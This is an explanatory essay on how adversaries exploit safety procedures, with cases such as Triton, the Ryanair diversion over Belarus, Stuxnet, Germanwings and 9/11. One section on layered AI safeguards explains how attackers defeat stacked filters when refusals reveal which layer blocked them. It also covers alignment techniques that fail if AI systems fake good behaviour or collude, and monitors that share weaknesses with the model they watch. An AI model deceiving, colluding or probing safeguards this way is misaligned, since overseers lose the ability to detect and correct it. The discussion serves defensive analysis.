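In 2017 attackers targeted redundant safety controllers at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Triconex models made by Schneider Electric, are computers that work separately from the ordinary plant controls and shut the process down when conditions become dangerous. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency, describes the intrusion as a nearly unprecedented compromise of a safety system, although the Stuxnet worm had earlier targeted industrial controllers.

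Each Triconex controller contains three processor modules. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, all three run the same logic and vote on the output in every cycle, and the controller removes a module that disagrees with the other two. This protects the plant if a stray particle flips a bit in one module. But the three modules shared the same firmware, the built-in software that runs them, and the attackers had found a flaw in it that the maker didn't know about.

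*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) reports that the attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. The refinery had not properly separated that system from its other networks. Each controller also had a physical key switch to prevent changes to its program, but Dragos found that staff had left it in the position that allows changes.

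The attackers installed malware now known as Triton that could have let them reprogram the controllers to ignore dangerous conditions. Instead, some of the controllers shut the process down. The security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), found that the program code in the redundant processors had failed a validation check. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* reports that the FBI traced the shutdown to bugs in the malware.

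The redundancy therefore helped by exposing intruders whom nobody had noticed for a year, but it did so because they made a mistake. A check that compares three copies detects differences between them, so it will probably pass three copies that somebody has altered correctly and in the same way.

The refinery's support staff also didn't recognise the trips as a security problem at first, and the company called in specialists only after repeated failures. Plant operations stopped for more than a week, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attack methods. The US Treasury later attributed the attack to a Russian government research institute and sanctioned the institute.

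### Are very reliable designs already secure?

Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at the aerospace company Honeywell, has argued that safety engineering protects against more attacks than security specialists suppose. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, part of an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Driscoll (2016) considered systems that may fail at most about once in ten million hours. At such low rates, he wrote, Murphy is "indistinguishable from Satan", because chance could also produce the worst thing a human attacker could do. He made one exception, for coordinated attacks on independent components. If a system met its safety target but was still open to other attacks that threaten safety, then in his view its safety case had never been valid.

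Chris Johnson, a computing professor at Glasgow, replied that attackers also probe repeatedly and plan strategically, so Murphy would have to be "very persistent and energetic". Driscoll answered that he had seen three-way Byzantine failures happen several times a minute, though he had nowhere near ten million hours of hands-on experience. A worn circuit can send a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1, so an accidental fault can give two machines different information.

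But the 32-bit checksum described earlier is a counterexample to the general claim. Suppose 400 messages an hour arrive with completely random corruption. Each one passes the check with probability 2.3 × 10^-10, so a bad message gets through about once in 11 million hours and the link meets Driscoll's target. Eve can still alter a payment order and correct its checksum on the first try. She attacks one message on one link, without a coordinated attack on independent parts. Random corruption could produce the same message, but so rarely that a designer working to the target can ignore it.

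The exception for coordinated attacks is also large. Engineers often arrive at very low failure rates by multiplying the rates of independent parts. Two such parts that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together once in 100 million, but most of that reliability is lost if an opponent can disable both. In *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, StJohn-Green similarly objects that conventional safety analysis assumes independent, random failures and honest people working on the system.

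Nobody can easily check whether a system meets such a target, either. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years of running one machine. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. Driscoll's argument applies only to a correctly designed system, and owners usually have to take the correctness of the design on trust. His argument still gives a reason to include any security hole that could cause an accident in the safety analysis, because a random failure may trigger it as well.

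### Layers of AI safeguards

AI developers now rely on redundancy too. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, put separate filters on what users type and what the model writes, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and have staff review the worst cases. Engineers call this defence in depth. The usual illustration is the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

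If each of five layers fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all five, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is 10 million times higher. If the layers always fail together, it is 1 in 100, the same as for a single layer, so the other four add no protection.

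An opponent can get past even independent layers in relatively few attempts if he can tell which one stopped him. Suppose there are five layers, one attempt in 100 gets past each, and he can keep whatever worked while he tries to pass the next. He needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 500 in all. If he learned only whether he had beaten all five at once, he would need about 10 billion. Telling users which rule a request broke may therefore remove much of the benefit of having several layers.

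*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, and warns that multiplying the failure probabilities of components gives a false sense of control. The harm comes from the multiplication. The picture is fairly harmless, since it doesn't explain why the holes in the layers line up. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that methods built for random hardware faults suit AI badly because AI failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur until somebody changes it.

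Whether AI safeguards share weaknesses is thus an important question, and Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made a first attempt to answer it. They looked at seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend:

- Training on human ratings of the system's answers.
- Training on ratings by another AI system.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system.
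- Debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which finds the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and alters it.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker systems and then trains a stronger one on the result.

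They then considered seven conditions that might defeat these techniques. The table below shows how many of the techniques each condition threatens, according to their summary table.

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the extra cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Systems learn early to fake good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
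| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a system misbehave broadly | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | 6 | 0 |

The two kinds of training on ratings and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques for developers to adopt. All three could fail under five of the seven conditions, so combining them adds little protection against those conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but are harder to adopt. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since only the last condition in the table threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them but note that whether debate works in practice is an open question.

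Dung and Mai reached these counts by reasoning about each technique, which they call exploratory. No experiment measured how often the techniques fail together, and two techniques may share a weakness but fail on different occasions. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its text lists deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, but its table shows the technique as having neither. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls on finished systems, which make up most of the five layers in the example above. They consider these controls promising additions because the controls work so differently from training.

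Deception and collusion differ from the other conditions because the AI system itself is the adversary. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both have the same weaknesses. A monitor from another company is probably a better choice, but it may not be independent, since programs from rival companies' models often failed on the same inputs in the coding experiment by Ron and colleagues.

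## Checking what sets the procedure off and where it ends

Backups are useful only if the procedure starts when it should. An alarm may fail by chance, ringing when nothing is wrong or staying quiet in a real emergency. An opponent can cause whichever failure suits him, such as setting off a fire alarm to empty a building or disabling it before starting a fire. The safe state in which the procedure ends also needs checking, because an opponent may want the plant stopped or the door unlocked.

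### A false bomb threat over Belarus

On 23 May 2021, Ryanair flight 4978 was flying from Athens to Vilnius with 122 passengers and four infants. As it entered Belarusian airspace, an air traffic controller in Minsk told the pilots that there was a bomb on board that might go off over Vilnius. He recommended landing in Minsk, and they did. Searchers found no bomb, but five passengers did not reboard, including Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist whom the Belarusian authorities arrested.

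The UN's civil aviation agency investigated, and ICAO's *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022) describes the airline's playbook for such threats. The airline's operations centre assesses the threat and gives the pilots a colour:

- Green means that there is no credible threat, and the flight continues.
- Amber means that the centre is unsure. The flight continues or diverts to an airport that the centre or the national authorities choose.
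- Red means that the threat is credible. The pilots land at the nearest suitable airport, as air traffic control or the national authorities direct.

The airline had assumed that its operations centre would hear about a threat before the pilots did. This time the pilots heard first and could not reach the centre, because the frequency on their flight plan belonged to a ground-handling company's radio in Vilnius with a range of only 20 to 30 nautical miles. So they asked the controller in Minsk for the threat's colour code.

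The controller later told ICAO that he had passed the question to a man in the control room who he thought was a KGB officer. The man replied, "Let's make it red." The pilots had their answer within a minute of asking, and about two minutes later they declared an emergency and turned towards Minsk. ICAO found that they had followed the airline's procedure correctly, and that the flight would probably not have gone to Minsk if they had reached the operations centre. The centre's staff later saw the text of the threat and concluded that they would not have rated it red.

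The evidence that the threat was a pretext is strong. The controller, who had secretly recorded the events on his phone, said talk of a bomb began before the plane left Athens. Belarus said Minsk airport had received the threat by email at 09:25. Records from the Swiss email provider show only one message to that airport, sent at 09:56, about 26 minutes after the controller warned the pilots. In July 2022 ICAO (2022) announced that its Council had concluded that the threat was "deliberately false" and that senior Belarusian officials had ordered it passed to the crew. Russia's representative objected to blaming Belarus.

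The operation needed no hacking, because the pilots' playbook required them to act on a colour and the opponent controlled the only people who could give them one. The short range of the Vilnius radio would hardly matter in most emergencies, because someone who makes a hoax threat rarely also runs the local air traffic control. For each trigger, a designer should therefore find out who can send the signal, and whether the people receiving it can confirm it by a route the sender doesn't control.

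Requiring confirmation has a drawback, though. If the airline had told its pilots to accept a colour only from the operations centre, these pilots would have had no colour and would still have had to decide what to do about a possible bomb. Controllers give most warnings in good faith, and ignoring a true one could kill everybody on board. A better radio link would have helped in both cases.

### Locking people out of their own accounts

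Many computer systems lock an account after several wrong passwords in a row. This stops a thief from trying thousands of passwords, and an owner who forgets the password only has to wait a short time. But the lock triggers no matter who enters the wrong passwords, so anybody who knows a username can lock its owner out on purpose.

If five wrong passwords lock an account for 30 minutes, an attacker can keep one person out indefinitely with five guesses every half-hour, or 240 a day. Keeping 1,000 employees out takes 240,000 guesses a day, which is fewer than three a second. An employee who locks herself out twice a year by forgetting her password loses one hour of access, but an attacker can lock her out for all 8,760 hours of the year.

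The attacker can also avoid triggering the lockout. If he tries one common password on each of the 1,000 accounts, he makes 1,000 guesses without bringing any account near the limit of five. Lowering the limit would not stop him, and would make it even easier to lock people out. Slowing down guesses from suspicious sources and requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, usually work better because they burden the guesser more than the owner.

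### Showing the operators yesterday's readings

Stuxnet was malware that attacked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed an early version that increased the pressure in the machines while hiding the change from the operators:

1. The malware placed itself between the sensors and the plant's own control program. At first it passed every signal through unchanged.
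2. When the process reached certain conditions, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings.
3. During the attack it played those 21 seconds back in a loop. The control-room screens showed normal operation, and any alarm software received the same false readings.

A faulty sensor usually sticks at one value, drifts or goes dead, and engineers write alarms for these faults. These alarms will not detect an attacker replaying a recording of real readings, because the recording has the right average and the usual small fluctuations. Software could look for readings that repeat exactly every 21 seconds, but an attacker who expected this could make a longer recording or add noise.

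Broken machines would not necessarily have alerted the operators either. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, this type of centrifuge often broke in normal use. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency said failures could reach 10% a year. That would be about two a week among 1,000 machines, so a few extra failures could easily look like bad luck.

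One defence is a device that works without the controller, such as a mechanical pressure gauge or a relief valve that a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high. Operators can also make small, unannounced changes to the process and check that the readings change to match, since a replayed recording will not respond. They would have to do this routinely, because nothing would look wrong during the attack.

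### How many sensors an opponent must reach

Under the invented plant's two-out-of-three rule, an opponent has to make two sensors read high to fake a leak. To hide a real leak, he also has to deal with two, because one working sensor is not enough to start the shutdown. Other voting rules change these numbers:

| Sensors that must read high | Sensors needed to fake a leak | Sensors needed to hide a leak |
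|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |

If the rule requires k of n sensors to report a leak, an opponent must compromise k sensors to fake a leak. Hiding a leak requires compromising n − k + 1, because the opponent can leave only k − 1 working. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, making one attack harder makes the other easier. Extra sensors can make both attacks harder, but only if the opponent has to compromise each one separately.

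A serious leak is missed by chance only if the sensor vote fails at the same time. With one serious leak every ten years and the earlier estimate of 12 failed votes per 10,000 leaks, the engineers would expect this about once every 8,000 years. A saboteur can cause both events in one night by silencing two sensors and then opening a valve.

False alarms can also lead to missed alarms. After the fourth false siren in a week, the plant's manager might disconnect the sensors or tell the staff to wait for confirmation. An opponent could cause the false alarms to bring this about, then release the gas.

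### Doors that unlock and doors that lock

Designers call a system fail-safe if it protects people when it breaks down, and fail-secure if it keeps intruders out when it breaks down. In an electric door lock, the two can conflict. A fail-safe lock opens when the power fails, so nobody gets trapped in a fire. A fail-secure lock stays shut, so a power cut doesn't open the room where a hospital keeps its drugs.

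If power cuts happen only by chance, the designer can compare how often each kind of harm would follow and choose the lock accordingly. But an intruder who can cut the power can open every fail-safe door in the building whenever he likes. Fail-secure doors stop him, but the same power cut might trap people inside.

Many buildings avoid this problem with a door that stays locked from the outside but always opens from the inside when somebody pushes a bar. This works when the people who need to escape are inside and the intruders are outside.

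### Germanwings flight 9525

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliners to have cockpit doors strong enough to resist bullets and forced entry. Engineers also had to allow for pilots falling ill behind a locked door. The French air accident investigators, the BEA, explain how the door on one Airbus A320 dealt with both dangers:

- Crew members outside could enter a normal code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit. The pilots could then look at a camera picture and unlock the door.
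- If the pilots didn't respond, the crew could enter an emergency code. The buzzer sounded for 15 seconds, and then the door unlocked for five seconds.
- A pilot could refuse either request by moving a switch to "lock". This disabled the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot could repeat it. It protected the cockpit from a hijacker who had forced someone to reveal the code.
- If the lock's power failed, the door unlocked but stayed closed.

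On 24 March 2015 that aircraft was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf as Germanwings flight 9525. The captain left the cockpit at the start of the cruise. The co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked. He did not respond to the buzzer, intercom calls, blows on the door or air traffic controllers. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

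The lock worked as designed. It responds the same way to a pilot keeping out a hijacker and a suicidal co-pilot keeping out his captain, because in both cases someone outside enters a code and someone inside moves the switch to "lock". The BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". The designers had to choose which side could overrule the other, and they chose the cockpit because they expected attackers to come from the cabin.

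The crash also showed the limits of the second pilot as a backup. Medical standards allow pilots a risk of sudden illness of up to about 1% a year, because another pilot can take over. But if one pilot crashes the plane deliberately, the other may be locked out or unable to overpower them. The BEA suggested that the allowed risk should be at least 100 times smaller for mental disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash, though it accepted that this might be hard to achieve.

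The BEA considered several new door designs, including fingerprint access for the crew, a key that a departing pilot takes along, and moving the strong door back to enclose a lavatory. It judged that each would weaken security or add cost for little security benefit. It recommended no change to the doors because it considered hijacking a greater threat than pilot suicide. Illegitimate use of the lock was also rare, as far as anyone knew. FlightGlobal reported data from ten European airlines suggesting that pilots used the manual lock about once in 250,000 flights. The European task force that collected the data conceded that nobody had fully assessed how someone inside might misuse the lock.

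### Putting a second person in the cockpit

The crash led to changes in the rules for crews rather than in the doors. Three days after it, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. For example, when one pilot goes to the lavatory, a flight attendant comes in and can open the door if something goes wrong.

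In 2016 EASA relaxed its recommendation to keep two authorised people in the cockpit and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Pilots' and flight attendants' unions in Germany had suggested dropping the rule, and Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, eventually did so. On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the lavatory. The plane flew on autopilot, unsupervised, for about ten minutes, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025). The Express Tribune's *Lufthansa flight left pilotless for 10 minutes* reported that the captain used the emergency code after failing to get in the normal way. The Spanish investigators said the incident showed the benefit of having another authorised person in the cockpit.

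EASA restored the two-person recommendation on 18 May 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) notes that the United States, China and Japan already require two people, and that experience there and at European airlines with the same policy has not revealed risks that outweigh the benefits. The new text is more specific about the second person. A flight attendant needs adequate experience with the airline and training for the role, and must not sit in a pilot's seat. The recommendation is not binding, and national regulators may accept other measures that are equally safe.

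The rule protects better against a pilot falling ill than against a pilot crashing on purpose. A flight attendant can easily open the door for the captain if the co-pilot has fainted, but stopping a determined co-pilot is much harder, and the BEA found earlier cases in which even another pilot could not do it. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately flew into the ground while his co-pilot was in the cockpit, killing 44 people. The second person might still discourage a suicidal pilot, or let the captain in sooner. The rule also gives more people access to the cockpit, any of whom could be an attacker, although the European task force knew of no incident that the practice had caused.

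### Stopping a reactor, and who might want it stopped

In an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, control rods move into the core and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods and they fall in within a few seconds.

Fail-safe design works very well here because the hazard doesn't change in response to the plan. Uranium can't time an emergency for when the rods are stuck, and gravity pulls just as hard after the operators publish their procedure. Engineers can test how fast the rods fall, and the result will still apply in an emergency if nobody has interfered with the equipment.

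Shutting down a reactor doesn't make it safe on its own. Radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat, initially about 6% or 7% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, so the plant needs working cooling systems for a long time afterwards. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted. An attacker could deliberately cause a shutdown and then disable the cooling, so the check has to cover everything the safe state depends on.

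An attacker may also just want to stop the electricity supply. A 1,000-megawatt station selling power at £60 per megawatt-hour loses £1.44 million in sales for each day it is shut down. An attacker could cause that loss without defeating the protection system, because a convincing false signal would make the system shut the station down. Grids keep spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of a large power station, but it might not be enough if an attacker tripped several stations at once.

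Operators may also shut down their own systems in response to an attack. In May 2021 the company that runs Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, halted the pipeline for about five days after criminals attacked its business computers with ransomware. Many petrol stations ran dry. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's control systems. Stopping was a reasonable precaution because the company didn't know how far the intruders had got, but it also increased the pressure to pay the ransom.

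### A trading halt that investors could see coming

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading after prices move by a set amount, to give investors time to calm down. China introduced one on 1 January 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, trading stopped for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved more than 5%. If the move exceeded 7%, the market closed for the rest of the day.

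On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and the first halt took effect. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that losses reached the 7% limit only seven minutes after trading resumed, because investors were rushing to sell before the market closed. On 7 January the market closed for the day after 13 minutes of trading, and that evening the authorities suspended the rule. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called its four days the shortest life of any trading rule in the history of China's markets.

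Suppose an investor intends to sell some shares this afternoon. The index is down 5%, and if it falls another two percentage points, she won't be able to sell until tomorrow, perhaps at a much lower price. So she might sell now, which would push the price down a little, bring the limit closer, and give other investors more reason to sell too.

Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with such a rule. In the model, prices become much more volatile and trading surges as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their data support these predictions. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, also found the effect in more than 30 million observations of trading around the Chinese halts. It was stronger for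 the full-day closure than for the 15-minute pause. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed how prices adjusted to new information.

The evidence from China is limited, however, because it covers only two days of halts, and not every analysis of them has found a magnet effect. Prices were also falling for other reasons. Shares in Hong Kong lost 7% over the same days, compared with 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen. A spokesman for China's securities regulator said that the rule was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

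The thresholds probably made things worse. Analysts cited by Fortune thought they were too low and too close together. In the United States, trading pauses after falls of 7% and 13% and stops for the day only after 20%, so investors who return from a pause are further from a full-day closure. Wider gaps should make these closures rarer, but investors who see one approaching will still have a reason to sell early.

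These investors were protecting their own savings by acting before the halt, and did not need to want a crash. A procedure can therefore fail because people anticipate it, even if nobody is trying to defeat it. A rule that limits bank withdrawals in a crisis can have the same problem, because customers who expect the limit will hurry to withdraw their money first.

### The cost of a false shutdown at the invented plant

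The engineers at the invented plant can put rough numbers on a false trigger. Suppose one false shutdown costs £200,000 in lost production and restarting, and faulty sensors cause one every five years. The cost of chance false alarms is then 0.2 × £200,000 = £40,000 a year, which seems a fair price for a procedure that saves lives. For an opponent, the engineers should replace the rate of sensor faults with the number of times he could cause a shutdown:

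| Cause of false shutdowns | Number a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | 0.2 | £40,000 |
| An opponent once a month | 12 | £2.4 million |
| An opponent once a week | 52 | £10.4 million |

Each shutdown costs the same as before, but a weekly attack makes the annual cost 260 times larger. The cost could be higher still if restarting is difficult. The refinery hit by the Triton attack, for example, was shut down for more than a week.

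The last row is an upper limit, because the staff would probably catch the opponent or change the procedure long before the year ended. A more realistic estimate is the cost of one shutdown times the number he could cause before somebody stopped him. If he could cause three, the loss would be £600,000.

Requiring all three sensors to read high would force an opponent to reach one more of them to fake a leak, but a low reading from any one sensor could then hide a real leak. If each sensor independently misses 1% of leaks, the system would miss 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, which is about 100 times the 0.03% it would miss under the two-out-of-three rule.

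Locked housings for the sensors might be a better investment. Suppose they cost £30,000 and would stop the person with the can of test gas. They would have no value in an analysis of random failures, because they would not prevent sensor faults. Against an opponent who could cause £600,000 of losses, they pay for themselves if the chance that he appears during their lifetime is more than 5%. The engineers may be unable to estimate that chance precisely, but they only need to decide whether it is above or below 5%. They would also have to check that the housings still let gas reach the sensors and that staff can open them quickly for calibration.

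## Checking what an opponent gains from knowing the steps

Some opponents care only about what people do after the siren, not about causing a false shutdown. The invented plant's fixed route leaves frightened people with fewer decisions to make. A fixed list of steps also makes people less likely to skip one, and it lets strangers work together. A fire crew that has never visited the plant can go straight to the supervisor at the gate and ask who is missing.

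### Surgical checklists

Researchers have measured how much a fixed list helps in surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item list at eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. Its steps include having patients confirm their identity and operation, marking the part of the body to operate on, and pausing formally as a team.

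The study covered 3,733 operations before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Simple checklist reduces postoperative complications* (2009), major complications fell from 11% of patients to 7%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. About 32 patients in the second group died, compared with about 59 if the death rate had not changed.

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario encouraged all of its hospitals to use it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted it, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. The death rate was 0.71% before and did not change significantly.

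The difference has several possible explanations. The death rate in the Ontario hospitals before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it, so the Ontario hospitals had less room to improve. Staff who have to use a list may also tick the boxes without doing the checks, and three months may be too short for habits to change. The 2009 study compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of its result. A fixed list probably helps most where people were skipping steps and the list gets them to stop.

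Whatever its benefit, a surgical checklist loses nothing by being public. An infection can't use the knowledge of what the surgeon will check next.

### Hijackings before September 2001

US airline crews also had a fixed procedure for hijackings, called the Common Strategy. The 9/11 Commission (2004) traces it to experience with scores of hijackings since the 1960s. Crews learned to comply with hijackers' demands, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the military. *The Four Flights*, a statement by the commission's staff, adds that airlines advised crews to stall and not to try to overpower hijackers or negotiate with them.

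The advice was based on evidence that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. But it also depended on the assumption that hijackers wanted something they could bargain for, usually asylum or the release of prisoners. An official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The agency's training material gave crews no guidance on what to do if the hijackers became violent.

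Cooperation was reasonable, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose that resisting leads to five more deaths than cooperating when the hijackers want asylum, and 100 fewer when they intend to crash the plane. Cooperating is then the better policy as long as fewer than 1 in 21 hijackings are suicide attacks, and the FAA assumed that none were.

Hijackers decide what share of hijackings are meant to end in a crash, and those who want to crash a plane benefit most from a crew that has learned to cooperate. The Common Strategy was a plan for dealing with adversaries, yet it relied on the history of hijackings much as an engineer relies on records of stuck valves.

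On 11 September the attackers began as earlier hijackers had. They took over by force or threats, moved people away from the front of the plane, and on three of the four flights claimed to have a bomb, which was probably fake. On American Airlines Flight 11 a hijacker announced that the plane was returning to the airport. The Commission's staff concluded that the crews had no reason to depart from their training.

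Anyone who had followed earlier hijackings could expect a crew to cooperate, so the hijackers did not need the training manual. The checkpoint rules were equally easy to learn. The airlines' guide for screeners allowed knives with blades under four inches, and the hijackers mostly used such knives.

A stronger barrier would not have helped much while crews still followed the same procedure. Early in 2001, when some people proposed reinforced cockpit doors, the chairman of the security committee at the pilots' union said he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

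The plan for calling in the air force had a similar weakness. Air traffic controllers expected the pilot to report a hijacking by radio or by setting the transponder, which identifies an aircraft on radar, to code 7500. The request for help would then go up through FAA headquarters to the Pentagon and the office of the Secretary of Defense. If officials there approved, fighters would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. The attackers turned off the transponders on three of the four planes, and Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center about 32 minutes after the hijacking began. The Commission judged the protocol "unsuited in every respect" to what happened.

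### United 93

United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark for San Francisco at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late, carrying 33 passengers, seven crew members and four hijackers. By 9:03 two other planes had hit the World Trade Center. At 9:19 Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, began warning the 16 flights he was handling about cockpit intrusions. The warning reached Flight 93 a few minutes later, and the captain, apparently puzzled, asked him to confirm it. The hijackers attacked two minutes later, at 9:28.

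A hijacker told the passengers that there was a bomb on board and that they should stay in their seats. At least ten passengers and two crew members telephoned people on the ground and told them what was happening. In at least five of the calls, they discussed the attacks on the World Trade Center. They now knew that staying in their seats would not save them. According to one caller, they voted on whether to rush the hijackers.

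The passengers' assault began at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijackers struck. The hijacker flying the plane rolled it from side to side and then pitched it up and down to throw the passengers off balance, but they kept coming. A few minutes later the hijackers flew the plane into a field in Pennsylvania, killing everyone on board. The field was about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where the hijackers had intended to hit the Capitol or the White House.

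Passengers on the other flights had less time or less information. On United 175, one man told his mother that the passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit, but the plane crashed about four minutes after his first call. On American 77, Barbara Olson heard about the earlier crashes from her husband, but the 9/11 Commission describes no attempt to retake that plane.

The attackers' advantage over the passengers thus lasted about 70 minutes from the first crash, until one group learned what cooperation would lead to. It might have lasted longer if Flight 93 had left on time. Information also travelled outside official channels. On Flight 11, the flight attendant Betty Ong called an airline reservations office, although she had been trained to communicate with the cockpit, and the airline learned much of what it knew about the hijacking from her call.

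### The new guidance for crews

Congress gave the FAA 60 days to write new guidance, and the agency issued it in January 2002. According to the Associated Press' *Flight crews to be taught how to stop hijackers*, flight attendants would learn self-defence, and pilots would learn to use the aircraft against attackers by depressurising the cabin or turning sharply. Travel Weekly's *FAA sets new guidance on crew hijack training* reported that the guidance also told pilots to land as soon as possible, to leave hijackers less time to use the plane as a weapon, and told crews to treat any passenger disturbance as a possible diversion.

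The revised Common Strategy has four threat levels, which the FAA's *Reporting of Threats in Accordance with the Common Strategy* (2006) sets out:

1. Disruptive behaviour, such as verbal threats.
2. Physical abuse, such as pushing or hitting.
3. Life-threatening behaviour, such as showing a weapon.
4. An attempt to break into the cockpit, or an actual break-in.

Examples of the fourth level include disturbed people, hijackers with a goal and suicidal hijackers. The level depends on what a person does, so crews can decide how serious the threat is without relying on the assumption about motives that failed in 2001.

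But the new steps are also predictable. Someone who wants a flight to land early may now be able to force a landing by starting a fight, and the stronger cockpit doors installed after the September 11 attacks allowed the Germanwings co-pilot to lock out his captain. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can write a procedure for every situation.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration had not set measures of the new training's effectiveness or required airlines to set any. Of the 19 airlines the auditors interviewed, 12 said that the agency had not given them enough material to teach parts of the training.

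### Bombs aimed at rescuers

When a bomb goes off, police officers, firefighters and paramedics hurry to the scene. On 16 January 1997, two bombs exploded at a family planning clinic in Sandy Springs, a suburb of Atlanta, the second after emergency services had arrived. Newspapers at the time reported six or seven people hurt. The Justice Department later said the second bomb injured more than 50 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plea Deal Is Reached in Olympic Bombing*.

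That day the local US attorney, Kent Alexander, said "there was no reason to think there was a second device", according to Minnesota Daily's *Two blasts rock abortion clinic; 6 are hurt*. *The Nightmare Becomes Reality* (1997), a column in the firefighters' magazine Firehouse, called the attack the first in which a terrorist had planted a secondary device in the United States, and warned that every fire department would have to rethink its planning and training.

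Five weeks later, on 21 February, a bomb exploded at the Otherside Lounge, a gay and lesbian nightclub in Atlanta. This time a police officer spotted a second bomb outside, and a bomb squad set it off safely. When the bomber, Eric Rudolph, agreed to plead guilty in 2005, an official credited that officer with saving lives, according to a CNN transcript (2005).

Rudolph could predict that rescuers would come, roughly when, and where they would stand. The emergency services can't hide that they come to explosions, so they changed what they do on arrival. The 1997 training film *Surviving the Secondary Device*, which drew on the experience of Georgia's emergency workers, advised crews to expect a second bomb, keep people further back, move victims out quickly and preserve the evidence. The US Fire Administration's guidelines, as summarised by the workplace safety agency OSHA, also tell responders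 to search for a second bomb before they move into the area.

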